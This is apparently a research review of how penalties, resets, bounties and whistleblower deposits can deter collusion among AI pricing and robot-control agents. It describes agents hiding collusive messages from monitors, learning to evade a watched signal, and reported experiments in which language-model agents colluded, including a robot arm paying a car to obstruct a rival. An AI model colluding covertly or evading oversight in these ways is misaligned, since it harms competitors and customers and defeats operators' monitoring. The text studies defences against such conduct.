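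### False alarms and undetectable messages

So far, only colluders have paid the penalty. Suppose that the monitor also penalises an honest round with probability a, the false-alarm rate. An honest agent now expects to lose aF per round, while a colluding agent expects g − pF. Colluding is worse when

F > g / (p − a)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the break-even penalty in the example rises from 60 to 75. The stability threshold rises from 50.25 to about 63 if a betrayer faces the same false-alarm rate as an honest agent.

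False alarms penalise honest agents too. At the break-even penalty, each honest agent loses an average of ag/(p − a) per round, which is 0.75 in the example. If the false-alarm rate is half the detection probability, this loss equals the per-round gain from colluding. An operator could return the average loss to every agent as a flat payment. This would not change the incentive, since colluders would receive it too. However, an honest agent would still occasionally lose 75 in a single round.

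The required penalty therefore depends on how well the monitor can tell collusion from honest behaviour. Ghanem's limit on detection, p ≤ a + √(ε/2), where ε measures the statistical difference between honest and colluding traces, implies a minimum penalty:

F ≥ g / √(ε/2)

If g is 3 and ε is 0.005, no monitor can make collusion unprofitable with a penalty below 60. If the colluders reduce ε a hundredfold, to 0.00005, by making their traces harder to distinguish from innocent ones, the minimum penalty rises to 600. When collusive messages are statistically identical to innocent ones, ε is zero and p equals a. Raising the penalty on messages then burdens honest and colluding agents equally, so no finite penalty deters collusion.

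Penalties tied to outcomes may still work. If two sellers use a perfectly hidden code to keep prices high, the operator can penalise the high prices instead of the messages. If a price monitor flags 30% of rounds with collusive prices (p = 0.3) and 5% of rounds with competitive prices (a = 0.05), the penalty in the example only has to exceed 12, however well the agents hide their messages.

A penalty can make collusion unprofitable only if some outcome differs when agents collude. A jump in costs can raise prices without any collusion, and the more often this happens, the closer the probability of a penalty without collusion (a) comes to the probability with it (p). If the harm is that one agent passes a secret to another, there may be no visible outcome until the receiver acts on it, and possibly none even then.

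### Certainty or severity

An operator can raise the expected penalty by detecting more collusion or by punishing it more heavily. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974 reprint) analyses this choice for human offenders. Someone who would have income Y from an offence faces the expected utility

pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is how much the person values an income. For a risk-neutral offender, only the product pF matters. A 5% chance of losing 60 deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of losing 6. Detection uses up police time and other resources, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to detect very few offences and punish them very heavily.

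The conclusion changes if offenders care about risk. Raising the severity of punishment by a given percentage deters offenders who dislike risk more than raising its probability by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for offenders who like risk. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction generally had the larger effect. In his framework, this implies that the offenders liked risk, so it no longer makes sense to reduce detection almost to zero. An agent trained to maximise its expected reward should be risk-neutral if training succeeds, but we cannot presume the same of a language model that reads about a fine in its instructions.

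Even for risk-neutral agents, certainty of punishment matters more relative to severity in the repeated game than in Becker's calculation. The table shows this for the same example (g = 3, b = 5, D = 0.95).

| Detection probability | Stops paying above | Becomes unstable above | Stops paying above, with 1% false alarms | Honest agent's average loss per round at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
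| 2% | 150 | 132.75 | 300 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 60 | 50.25 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 15 | 9 | 15.8 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 0.06 |

Frequent detection makes a penalty more likely and also ends collusion sooner, so partners have less future gain from staying loyal. In the example, collusion is unstable even without a penalty once the detection probability exceeds about 58%. False alarms are another reason to prefer frequent detection to severe penalties. A monitor that catches 2% of collusion and flags 1% of honest rounds requires a penalty of 300, so honest agents lose an average of 3 per round. Becker's policy of rare but severe punishment keeps losses low only if the authority almost never punishes the innocent. However, catching more collusion often means flagging more honest behaviour, so an operator may not be able to reach the higher detection rates further down the table while keeping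 false alarms at 1%.

Becker would also base the fine on the harm done instead of the offender's gain. For antitrust violations, he proposes fines that compensate society, increased to allow for offenders who escape conviction. Firms would then continue a practice only if their gain exceeded the harm to others.

In the standard pricing market, fines based on harm would be more than enough to deter collusion. When two sellers move from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, consumer surplus falls by about 0.39 per round and the sellers together gain 0.23. With a 5% detection probability, the fine is about 3.9 per seller, compared with a break-even penalty of 2.3. Becker acknowledges that harm may be difficult to measure, but an operator who bases fines on it does not need to know what each agent gained.

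### Fixed fines and price-related damages

The calculations so far treat collusion as all or nothing, but sellers also choose how far to raise their prices. A penalty that fails to prevent collusion might still moderate it. Harrington's 2005 model examines when this happens. A cartel chooses a price in every period, and the probability of detection depends on how much the price has changed since the previous period. It is lowest when the price stays the same. On detection, collusion ends and each firm pays a fixed fine F plus damages X, which build up as follows:

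Xₜ = βXₜ₋₁ + γx(Pₜ)

Here x(Pₜ) is the harm from the current price Pₜ, usually the overcharge on each unit times the number of units sold. The damage multiple γ is up to three under US law, and β is the share of earlier damages that a court can still establish one period later.

The cartel raises its price gradually, to avoid suspicion, and approaches a steady level P. At that level, the extra profit from a slightly higher price equals the expected cost of the extra damages:

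π′(P) = γx′(P) × Dp / (1 − Dβ(1 − p))

In this equation, π(P) is a firm's profit per period, p is the detection probability at a constant price, and the primes denote the change caused by a small price increase. The fixed fine F does not appear because at a steady price a small increase barely affects the chance of detection, and the fine is the same at every price. Without damages, the right side is zero and the cartel settles at the monopoly price. A fixed fine can slow the rise in prices or, if large enough, stop the cartel from forming, but it does not lower the long-run price of a cartel that does form.

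Price-related damages lower the collusive price, because every price increase adds to the damages eventually owed. A higher damage multiple or detection probability lowers the price further. In the standard pricing market, suppose D is 0.95, detection has a 5% chance per round at a steady price, courts award double damages, and evidence of a fifth of past damages disappears each round. The long-run price then falls from 1.925 to about 1.86, still far above the competitive price of 1.473. To restore competitive prices, these damages would generally have to be high enough to make collusion unprofitable.

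The price a cartel charges also depends on how damages vary with price. If damages are proportional to profit, the cartel again charges the monopoly price, because losing the same expected share of profit at every price does not change which price earns most. Calculating the overcharge from a lower competitive benchmark raises the damages on each unit, but it makes the cartel charge more, because firms can reduce total damages by selling fewer units at a higher price.

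The result on fixed fines depends on the assumption that price changes drive detection. Harrington assumes this because a model based only on price levels predicts that cartels raise prices sharply and then lower them. In documented cartels for citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine, prices instead began by rising over many periods. If the price level has a small effect on detection, a fixed fine lowers the long-run price slightly. If a monitor mainly flags high prices, a fixed fine can also lower prices, since charging less reduces the chance of paying it. The model also assumes that firms jointly choose the most profitable price path and that none is tempted to cheat, whereas independent learning agents do not plan together in this way.

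In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a version of price-related damages on language-model agents. With a prompt that had produced high prices, the collusion index fell from 0.569 to 0.080. An index of 1 is the monopoly price, and each condition had seven runs. The experiment had no fixed fine, and detection depended on the price level, so it does not test Harrington's comparison.

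### How often to reset

Resets reduce the gain from collusion instead of adding a penalty. Suppose that agents need S rounds to rebuild a shared code after a reset, earn no collusive gain while doing so, and then earn g per round until the next reset. If the operator resets them every T rounds, with T at least as large as S, their average gain per round is

g(1 − S/T)

With g = 3 and S = 10, a reset every 40 rounds reduces the average gain to 2.25, and a reset every 20 rounds reduces it to 1.5. If the operator resets every 10 rounds, the agents never finish rebuilding and gain nothing. Resets hurt agents that discount the future more, because the unproductive rounds come first. At D = 0.95, a reset every 20 rounds is equivalent to cutting the gain from 3 to about 1.1 per round.

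The formula assumes that rebuilding costs nothing and always takes the same time. If each rebuilding round costs an agent c, collusion is unprofitable when T is below S(1 + c/g). If c is 1, a reset every 13 rounds is enough. But agents may get faster at rebuilding with practice, or they may differ widely in speed, as the language models did after Cahyono wiped their memories.

Adding resets lowers the penalty required only if the monitor also detects and penalises attempts to rebuild the code. If it penalises only successful collusion, each round of successful collusion still earns g, and the break-even penalty remains g/p. If it also penalises rebuilding, the agents risk a penalty in every round but gain in only some of them. Assuming that they resume after each penalty, the break-even penalty falls to g(1 − S/T)/p. In the example, a reset every 20 rounds halves the break-even penalty from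 60 to 30.

A reset that also erases the agents' memory of past betrayals can make collusion unstable. This happens if competing is the only equilibrium of a single round and both agents are rational and know when the reset will come. Each can then betray the other in the last round before the reset without fear of retaliation. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. When resets come at random, the agents always have some chance of continuing, and with the payoffs in the example, the operator would have to reset them in more than 58% of rounds to make betrayal worthwhile.

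Let R be the operator's loss from the work that one reset disrupts, and h the harm from each round of successful collusion. The operator's average loss per round is h(1 − S/T) + R/T. If R is less than hS, this loss keeps falling as resets become more frequent, until T equals S and the agents never finish rebuilding. If R is greater than hS, each reset causes a greater loss than it prevents, so the operator does better without resets. Under these assumptions, occasional resets are never the best policy.

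## Can colluding agents be induced to report each other?

With a penalty of 20, the colluding agents in the repeated game have no reason to stop, because continuing is worth 20.5 to each of them and betraying the partner is worth only 5. The operator could raise the penalty to the break-even level of 60, or leave it at 20 and pay an agent to report its partner. If an agent can undercut its partner and report it in the same round, and a report always leads to a penalty, any reward above about 15.5 makes betrayal worth more than continuing to collude. The partner's penalty of 20 would cover a reward of that size.

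Antitrust authorities use two versions of this idea. Leniency spares a reporter the penalty, and a bounty also pays it. Leniency alone changes little in the example, where sparing a betrayer its fine lowers the penalty needed to break up the collusion only from 55.7 to 50.25. A bounty does much more. Suppose that there are n colluders and the reporter receives the penalties of all the others. Collusion then breaks down when

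b + (n − 1)F > (g − pF) / (1 − D(1 − p))

With two colluding agents, a penalty just above 17 is enough to induce reporting. With five, the threshold falls to 5.7 if each agent's gains stay the same. Agents that resume colluding after every penalty have more to lose by reporting, which raises the two-agent threshold to 27.5, still less than half the break-even penalty.

A bounty can work even if the monitor never detects anything. When p is zero, continuing to collude is worth 60 and no penalty deters it alone, but a penalty above 55 does if it goes to the reporter. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) derives this result for cartels in general, showing that finite fines can deter all of them if the first member to report receives what the others pay. Bounties are therefore attractive against covert collusion, where messages may be statistically identical to innocent ones. Agents that use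 a hidden code know its key, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding them for giving it to the overseer.

### Leniency in cartel enforcement

Economists first analysed leniency as a help to prosecutors. In Motta and Polo's model (*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, 2003), an authority investigates industries at random and offers reduced fines to firms that confess. Suppose a firm under investigation faces a 50% chance of a fine of 100, or a certain fine of 30 if it confesses. Ignoring the profit lost while collusion stops, confessing is cheaper, so a cartel can plan for every member to confess whenever an investigation opens, pay the 30 and resume colluding. The authority gets certain convictions and shorter investigations, but the lower expected fine also makes collusion more attractive. Motta and Polo find that the benefits outweigh this drawback when the authority has too few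 resources to prevent collusion outright.

In their model, leniency has no effect unless it also covers firms already under investigation. Spagnolo attributes this to the assumption that a firm can no longer be convicted once it breaks with its cartel, so immunity offers it nothing. Without that assumption, immunity for the first firm to report makes betrayal safer. It also makes members trust each other less, even before anyone reports.

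A weak leniency programme can strengthen collusion. When reporting carries little penalty, a colluder can credibly threaten to report any partner that breaks the agreement, which helps hold the group together. Spagnolo and Buccirossi found that this threat can stabilise exchanges of favours for bribes that would otherwise collapse. A large enough reward for reporting removes the problem, because nobody would then believe a partner's promise to stay silent.

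Reports rose sharply when authorities made their programmes more generous and predictable. According to officials Spagnolo consulted, the United States received about one application a year before its 1993 reform and up to three a month afterwards. More than half of the later applications arrived before any investigation had begun. South Korea offered cash to individual informants in 2002. It received no reports when the reward was capped at about $20,000, and five in eighteen months when the cap was about $100,000. Spagnolo thought even the next cap, about $1 million, was too low because informants often lose their careers and friends.

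An increase in reports does not show that there are fewer cartels. A programme that deterred every cartel would receive no applications, and applications could also rise because collusion had risen. Laboratory experiments can measure deterrence directly, but their results are mixed. In a repeated market game by Hinloopen and Soetevent, leniency led to fewer and shorter cartels, but convicted groups resumed colluding as often as they did without leniency. In an earlier one-shot experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, rewards did not increase deterrence, possibly because participants had only one round to understand the rules.

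### Deposits and anonymous reports

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a bounty scheme for AI agents that control robots and vehicles. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves, unless the system's manager confirms that it colluded. A smart contract, which is a blockchain program that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met, holds the deposits. The deposit gives an agent with no other assets something to lose, and a developer who relaunches a penalised agent under a new name has to pay again.

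An agent that wants to report its partners goes through five steps:

1. It sends the manager an encrypted notice with the number of colluders and a one-time payment address. A ring signature proves that some member of a group signed the notice without revealing which one.
2. The manager opens a contract and puts the reward into it. The reporter adds a reporting deposit as large as its honesty deposit.
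3. The reporter sends encrypted evidence naming the colluders and describing what they plan.
4. The manager watches whether the accused agents behave as the report describes.
5. If they do, the contract refunds the reporter and pays it its partners' honesty deposits. If they do not, the reporter loses its reporting deposit. Only the earliest valid report earns a reward.

The deposit has to be large enough for one report to earn more than colluding would. Liu and colleagues take the worst case, in which two agents capture all M tasks and share them. Each then makes M/2 times the profit per task, u, and a reporter receives one partner's deposit. The deposit D_h must therefore satisfy

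D_h ≥ Mu/2

The paper's simulation has 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each. Honest agents each earn about 7,000, which matches their share of the completed tasks with no costs deducted. With these figures, the bound requires a deposit of 50,000, about seven times what an honest agent earns in the entire run, but the simulation uses a deposit of 1,000. The proof that reporting always beats colluding therefore does not cover the experiment. A smaller deposit could still be enough, because the colluders gained far less than the worst case, but the paper bases its recommended minimum of 2,000 on the simulation results, not on the bound.

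### How colluders could fight back

Colluders might demand collateral from each other, which a member forfeits if it reports. With five agents and deposits of 1,000, collateral of more than 4,000 would outweigh the bounty. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to prevent this, since the group cannot confiscate collateral or retaliate without knowing who reported. They put the chance of guessing the reporter correctly at 10% because the simulation has ten agents. But usually only the colluders have evidence to report, and each knows whether it reported, so a member of a group of five has four suspects and a member of a pair has one. Colluders could also use a contract that destroys everybody's collateral whenever a report succeeds, which would not require identifying the reporter.

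Agents might accuse honest rivals to collect their deposits. Let ε be the probability that the manager accepts a false report. An agent that accuses n − 1 others expects to gain

ε(n − 1)D_h − (1 − ε)D_h

Liu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large deposit makes false accusation unprofitable on average. However, the deposit multiplies both the expected gain and the expected loss, so its size does not affect which is larger. False accusation is unprofitable only if the manager's error rate, ε, is below 1/n, which is 50% for an accusation against one agent and 20% for an accusation against four.

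An agent might also collude first, keep the profit and then report. The scheme pays nothing for reports made after the collusion has begun to cause damage, so the manager must know when the damage began. The accused agents could also abandon their plan so that the report looks false. Liu and colleagues answer that the reporter would then receive the collateral of those who withdrew, but that works only if the colluders had posted collateral with each other.

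### The simulated and physical experiments

The main simulation ran for 1,000 steps with ten agents choosing tasks from a common pool. Between two and five of them colluded, either by reserving tasks for one another or by sending one agent to block the others' way. Liu and colleagues repeated each condition 1,000 times. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of the tasks. Reserving tasks raised this to between 71.7% and 73.5% but disadvantaged the agents left out. Blocking lowered it to 62.3% with two colluders but raised it to 72.3% with five.

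Once one colluder reported the others, completion returned to between 70.5% and 70.6% in every condition. The researchers assigned one agent to report in each of these runs, so the result shows that a report restores normal work, not that agents would choose to report. When they added two false accusers, the manager rejected their accusations every time. The false accusers each lost one deposit, ending with about 6,000 compared with 7,000 for honest agents. The manager's judgement was perfect throughout, so the simulation does not test what happens when the manager makes mistakes.

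A separate test with language models gives better evidence about choice. With no deposit and no randomness in their outputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 colluded in every case. Gemini stopped entirely at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, it took deposits of between 3,000 and 4,000 to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero. Larger deposits raise both the penalty and the bounty, so Liu and colleagues also tested the scheme with parts removed. Without the bounty, GPT's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

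With the reward removed, DeepSeek colluded more at very large deposits, and its collusion rate reached 53% at a deposit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment alone cannot sustain deterrence. But an agent that weighs gains against losses would not collude more when it has more to lose, so the rebound may instead reflect how the model interpreted its instructions.

Liu and colleagues also compared their scheme with GroupGuard and SentinelNet, two defences that detect and isolate misbehaving agents, on question-answering and programming tests. Under one attack, a Qwen model protected by GroupGuard fell to 43% of its normal accuracy on a general knowledge test before recovering to 84%. They credit their own scheme with 100% on all eight tests, on the grounds that incentives stop the attack from starting. Incentives would not stop an agent that set out to sabotage the group regardless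 of its deposit, so they assumed the deterrent effect that the comparison should have tested.

In the physical test, two robot arms competed to pick up two red blocks while a robot car moved around them. Language models controlled all three. Without the scheme, the left arm offered the car a share of its profit to get in the right arm's way, and the left arm collected both blocks. The car also tried to auction its help to the two arms. After the researchers introduced deposits and rewards, the models said they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report others. Liu and colleagues describe these results in words and give no rates of collusion before and after, so the test illustrates the scheme's effect more than it measures it.

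### Reports still need checking

Liu and colleagues' "detection-free" approach still requires the manager to watch the accused agents before paying a reward. A report makes detection easier because the reporter names the agents and says what they will do, whereas a monitor on its own has to search all the agents' behaviour for anything suspicious. If the agents use a hidden code, the reporter can supply the key, and the manager can check whether the decoded messages predict what happens next.

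The required reward still depends on how often this check succeeds. In the two-agent game with a penalty of 20, suppose a reporter loses a deposit of 20 if the manager wrongly rejects its report. If the manager confirms 90% of true reports, the reward has to exceed 19.5, which the partner's penalty just covers. If it confirms half of them, the reward has to exceed 51. The manager confirms a report by letting the accused agents go ahead, so collusion that moves robots can do physical damage before the manager has proof.

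Reports of tacit collusion are harder still to induce. Idowu and colleagues point out that a pricing agent trained on profit may have no internal representation of colluding, and so nothing to report. They describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that treats a price cut as the report. The operator guarantees the revenue of the first seller that lowers its price, but pays only if rivals respond by cutting theirs. In the standard pricing market, a payment of 0.11 per round would cover what an undercutter loses when its rival retaliates. In theory the operator never pays, since each seller rushes to cut first and prices fall to the competitive level. But the sellers have to recognise the offer, and many of the agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied missed profitable price cuts that were already available.

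### Agents with no reason to betray each other

Bounties depend on a conflict between each colluder's interest and the group's. Spagnolo argues that bounties deter most when this conflict is greatest, and so would give the whole benefit to the first colluder to report. Two agents that share one reward have no such conflict. If one company owns both sellers in the example, then after a report one of its agents loses 20 and the other receives the bounty.

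A pair that shares its reward can even use reports to protect itself. Colluding in silence earns the two agents 6 per round, minus an expected 2 in penalties, leaving 4. If they can resume colluding after each report, reporting each other every round leaves only 2 with a bounty of 16, so they stay silent. With a bounty of 20, reporting leaves the full 6 because the bounty repays the penalty, and raising both by the same amount would not change this. Above 20, they profit from the reports alone. Spagnolo would cap the reward at the fines paid by the other members, so that groups cannot take turns to collect it. This cap rules out bounties above 20 but still allows a bounty of 20. To deter a pair that shares its reward, the operator needs a penalty above 60 and a bounty at least 6 below the penalty.

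Separate rewards may not be enough if the agents are copies of one model. The usual calculation holds the partner's choice fixed, but copies given the same information may choose alike. If both report and undercut at the same time, neither gains from undercutting, and each has an even chance of getting the reward of 16 or paying the penalty of 20. Each then expects to lose 2, whereas staying loyal would earn it 20.5. An agent that expects its copy to do whatever it does would therefore stay silent. But copies could equally all lean towards reporting, and then they would never begin to collude. It is unknown which tendency prevails, because none of Liu and colleagues' experiments compares groups of copies with mixed groups.

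The scheme also depends on agents treating money as important. A language model does not own its deposit, and it will treat its balance as important only if its training or instructions make it do so. Liu and colleagues accept that the scheme may work less well against irrational or malicious agents, and against groups that coordinate outside the system.

Large bounties also give agents a reason to start a conspiracy in order to report it. In the simulation, an agent that recruited four others and then reported them would collect 4,000 on top of its ordinary earnings of about 7,000. Agents that foresaw this would refuse to join, but less careful ones would lose their deposits to the recruiter. The European Union's leniency programme partly guards against this by excluding firms that coerced others into a cartel. A manager who wanted a similar rule would need to know who had proposed the plan,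 and anonymous reporting hides that.

Instead of relying on colluders to report each other, Idowu and colleagues suggest using separate agents that watch the others, do no business with them and earn rewards only for reports that prove correct. Such an agent does not share the colluders' reward, and the operator can build it on a different model. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, make a related case for paying a firm's employees directly, since their interests can differ from the firm's. But a separate watcher has no inside knowledge of any hidden code the colluders use, so it faces the same limits on detection as any other monitor.

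## Do agents shaped by training respond to penalties as a calculating firm would?

A firm that knows the fine and the risk of detection can work out that collusion is no longer profitable and stop before anyone catches it. Most pricing agents do not make this calculation. They act on estimates stored in a table or a network, so a penalty changes their behaviour only if those estimates change. Whether the break-even penalty deters them therefore depends on how it enters the estimates.

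### How a penalty reaches an agent

One way to apply a penalty is for the operator to subtract it from the agent's reward during training, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely. The agent needs no concept of fines or collusion, but it must experience the penalty while it is still learning. Penalising a signal that a monitor watches can also teach the agent to hide the signal and keep colluding.

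A penalty can also work as a threat that the agent understands. A language model may avoid a fine it has only read about in its instructions, whereas a table of price estimates reflects a fine only after one has been charged.

Operators can also retrain or replace agents that incur penalties. This changes the mix of agents in use, even if the penalised agent learns nothing. Calvano and colleagues assume similar selection when they argue that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimise.

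A fine on a company affects its agents only through one of these routes. If the accounts department pays the fine and the pricing software still receives sales profit as its reward, the fine does not change the agent's incentives. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that companies deploy pricing policies already trained offline. If such a policy no longer learns, a deduction from its reward has no effect until the next training run.

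The company can reason like Becker's offender, and it has more experience than any single agent. If it runs 1,000 colluding agents, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of a fine per round, it pays about one fine per round and can see from its accounts whether collusion loses money. But replacing an agent helps only if the new one behaves differently. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the price agents settle on can depend on which prices they happen to try, so retraining with the same reward may produce competition or the same collusion.

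### Why rare penalties may fail

Becker's cheapest policy, rare detection with severe punishment, assumes that offenders know the odds. An agent that learns only from its rewards has to discover those odds from experience. Suppose the collusive gain is 3 per round and the monitor detects one round of collusion in 1,000, so that the break-even penalty is 3,000. An agent that colludes for 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never being penalised, in which case its rewards are the same as if there were no penalty. If the monitor instead detects 5% of rounds, the break-even penalty is 60, and an agent that colludes for 100 rounds has a 0.6% chance of never being penalised.

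Q-learning shows what happens when a rare penalty does arrive. After each round, the agent updates its estimate for the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + D × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round receives. With α = 0.15 and D = 0.95, an agent that has colluded for a long time without a penalty values collusion at 60. A single penalty of 3,000 cuts that estimate to −390. If competing is worth 0, the agent stops colluding at once, and bringing the estimate back above 0 would take about 30 unpunished trials of collusion. If the agent no longer explores, those trials never happen. A rare, severe penalty can therefore stop a learner, but on average only after 1,000 rounds of collusion, whereas a calculating firm would not have started colluding.

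The same overreaction makes false alarms dangerous, because a penalty of 3,000 for an honest round could drive an agent away from competing just as firmly. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) report a related error among Q-learning agents that trade an asset. Large orders are competitive, but random price movements sometimes make them look bad, so the agents abandon them. The agents end up 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to that of a cartel, although no trader punishes another.

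A penalty can also have no effect on gradient training when every sampled session contains the same action. Tran and Yu trained small language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using groups of eight sessions. GRPO makes an action more likely if it earned more than the group's average and less likely if it earned less. If all eight sessions contain the same collusive action and one is penalised, that session makes the action less likely, but the other seven together make it more likely by the same amount. The changes cancel out however large the penalty is. Tran and Yu note that a group of identical samples gives no gradient, so agents have to vary their behaviour before they can learn anything from GRPO.

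### Profitable deviations that agents never try

Colluding agents already face one kind of incentive, the reaction of their rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested how well Q-learning agents had adapted to it. Each agent had a table with 225 rows, one for each combination of the two sellers' last prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million rounds each, then switched off learning, which left each agent with a fixed pricing rule.

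The one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, an agent gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards. An agent that considered no other deviation would be right to keep its price high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best deviation of any length. Once the partner's rule is fixed, each price leads to a known profit and a known next situation, so the seller is the only decision-maker and dynamic programming can solve the problem exactly. This method calculates the value of each of the 225 situations from the values of the situations that can follow, and repeats the calculation until the values are consistent. The resulting plan takes the partner's reactions into account, and the seller can keep deviating instead of returning to the old price. Such plans produced the average gain of 17.5%, and in all but one of the pairs at least one agent could have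 gained by deviating. In five more pairs, trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was 10.4%.

The agents missed these plans because they explored less as training went on. Early on, they often chose prices at random, but later play concentrated on a few combinations of prices. Most other entries in their tables were based on a handful of old trials or none.

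The agents were also not deterred by a real threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with a program that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, and then charged the equilibrium price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of agents had undercut the program. This result and the 80% fall in collusion when frozen agents met new partners suggest that the agents had learned how to behave with one particular partner, and that little of what they learned carried over to others.

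If collusion persists because agents never try anything else, a smaller penalty that only gives partners a reason to betray each other, or a bounty for reporting them, may have no effect, because betrayal is already profitable and the agents do not try it.

A penalty on high prices can still work during training, because the agent charges those prices and so experiences the penalty. But the penalty has to push the agent's estimated payoff for the high price below its estimate for another price, and that estimate may be out of date. Suppose an agent gains 3 per round from colluding, and its estimate for competing is −2 per round when the true figure is 0. The expected penalty must then exceed 5 per round before the agent tries competing. If the detection probability is 5%, the penalty must exceed 100, compared with 60 if the estimate were correct. The agent might also move to another high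 price whose estimate is just as unreliable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that "only an agent that carries a rule can be deterred". This is true of threats, but penalties in the training reward work even on an agent with no rule about the future, as long as it keeps learning. Continued exploration would help, because it corrects the agent's outdated estimates. An operator could also keep changing which agents are paired, since the agents that Calvano and colleagues rematched needed tens of thousands of rounds to coordinate again.

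### The case that agents learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues attribute high prices among the same kind of agents to learned punishment. In 2020 they found that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, and that agents gave up only 0.2% of the available value on average. This is compatible with the audit's 17.5%. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the procedure, the 0.2% is an agent's loss relative to changing one price and then returning to its old rule. The 17.5% is its loss relative to following the best plan, which may involve many changes.

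Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if punishment sustains it and spurious if agents merely overlook profitable price cuts. They simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and for which customers pay up to 2. When agents without memory, which cannot retaliate, explored at random, they learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that remembered the most recent prices also competed if they gave little weight to future profit, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit if they gave it enough weight.

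This dependence on patience is good evidence that Q-learning can take future losses into account, and so perhaps future penalties. If the agents were simply overlooking profitable price cuts, it is not obvious why they would do so only when they are patient. The audit does not explain the pattern, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained all their agents with the same discount factor, 0.95.

The direct evidence for punishment is weaker. It comes from tests in which one agent is forced to undercut its rival, and the rival lowers its price and then raises it again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of their 1,024 pairs, prices settled into the same pattern from every possible starting point. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence of a strategy aimed at defectors. Tran and Yu also classify Q-learning agents in this market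 as punishers, but they too tested only one-round deviations.

How agents explore can determine which kind of collusion appears. With optimistic initialisation, an agent starts with an exaggerated estimate of every price's value and keeps trying new prices as experience lowers its estimates for those it has tried. Calvano and colleagues found that agents exploring only in this way settled on prices well above cost, even when they had no memory or gave almost no weight to future profits. Adding random exploration brought prices down. An operator who wants agents to respond to penalties therefore has a reason to control how they explore as well as what they earn.

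### High prices without threats

*Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning agents can become locked into high prices without punishing anyone. In one version, the estimated value of every price starts at zero, and the agents choose prices at random, favouring those with higher estimates. If they all happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration period, only that price acquires a positive estimate, so they charge it forever afterwards and never learn that undercutting is profitable. The same proof applies to the competitive price. The paper's lower limit for the probability of this outcome comes from a single sequence of choices, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how often to expect it.

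Agents can even collude without knowing that they have a rival. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which record only their own actions and rewards. Two agents repeatedly choose a high or a low price. Each earns β if both choose high and γ if both choose low. If they choose differently, the agent with the low price earns 1 and the other earns 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so 1 > β > γ > 0.

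What an agent learns depends on how often the two happen to match. Let h be the share of an agent's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged the high price, and l the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also charged the low one. Its average reward is βh from the high price and 1 − (1 − γ)l from the low price. The high price therefore looks better when

βh + (1 − γ)l > 1

If the agents always match, h and l are both 1 and the condition holds, because β is greater than γ. If each agent chooses at random with equal probability, h and l are both close to one half and the condition fails. Douglas and colleagues prove that two copies of the same deterministic algorithm always learn to collude, because they always make the same choices. Agents that keep choosing at random at a fixed rate never collude in the long run, and agents whose random choices gradually stop sometimes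 do. Banning algorithms from using competitors' prices may therefore not prevent collusion.

Douglas and colleagues do not study penalties, but their formula can include one. Suppose the agents always match, and both pay a penalty F with probability p whenever they charge the high price. Their average rewards are then β − pF from the high price and γ from the low price, so the low price earns more on average once F exceeds (β − γ)/p, which is the break-even penalty g/p. Agents that know nothing about the monitor, the game or each other can therefore respond at the same threshold as a calculating firm, but only if they keep trying both prices and if penalties are frequent enough to affect their averages.

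### Penalising retaliation

If retaliation sustains collusion, an operator could penalise retaliation instead of high prices. Sivachandran and Paleja do this with a method called CURB. Using the last 500 rounds, it compares the prices an agent charged after its rival priced low (below the recent median) with those it charged after its rival priced high. It measures the difference as a total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

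CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward, in units of one seller's monopoly profit. With λ = 0.2, an agent whose prices after a rival's price cut never overlap with its usual prices loses a fifth of the monopoly profit in every round. A learner can easily detect this deduction, whereas it could miss a rare fine.

Every 100 rounds, CURB also updates each agent's estimates with five invented rounds in which that agent undercuts, earns the extra profit and meets no retaliation.

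The theorem behind CURB concerns agents whose learning settles on one of Abreu's simple penal codes, in which each player's defection triggers a set punishment. It assumes two players, finitely many actions, and rules that do not change over time. Retaliation cannot survive, it states, if

λ > W / (m/W − 2e)

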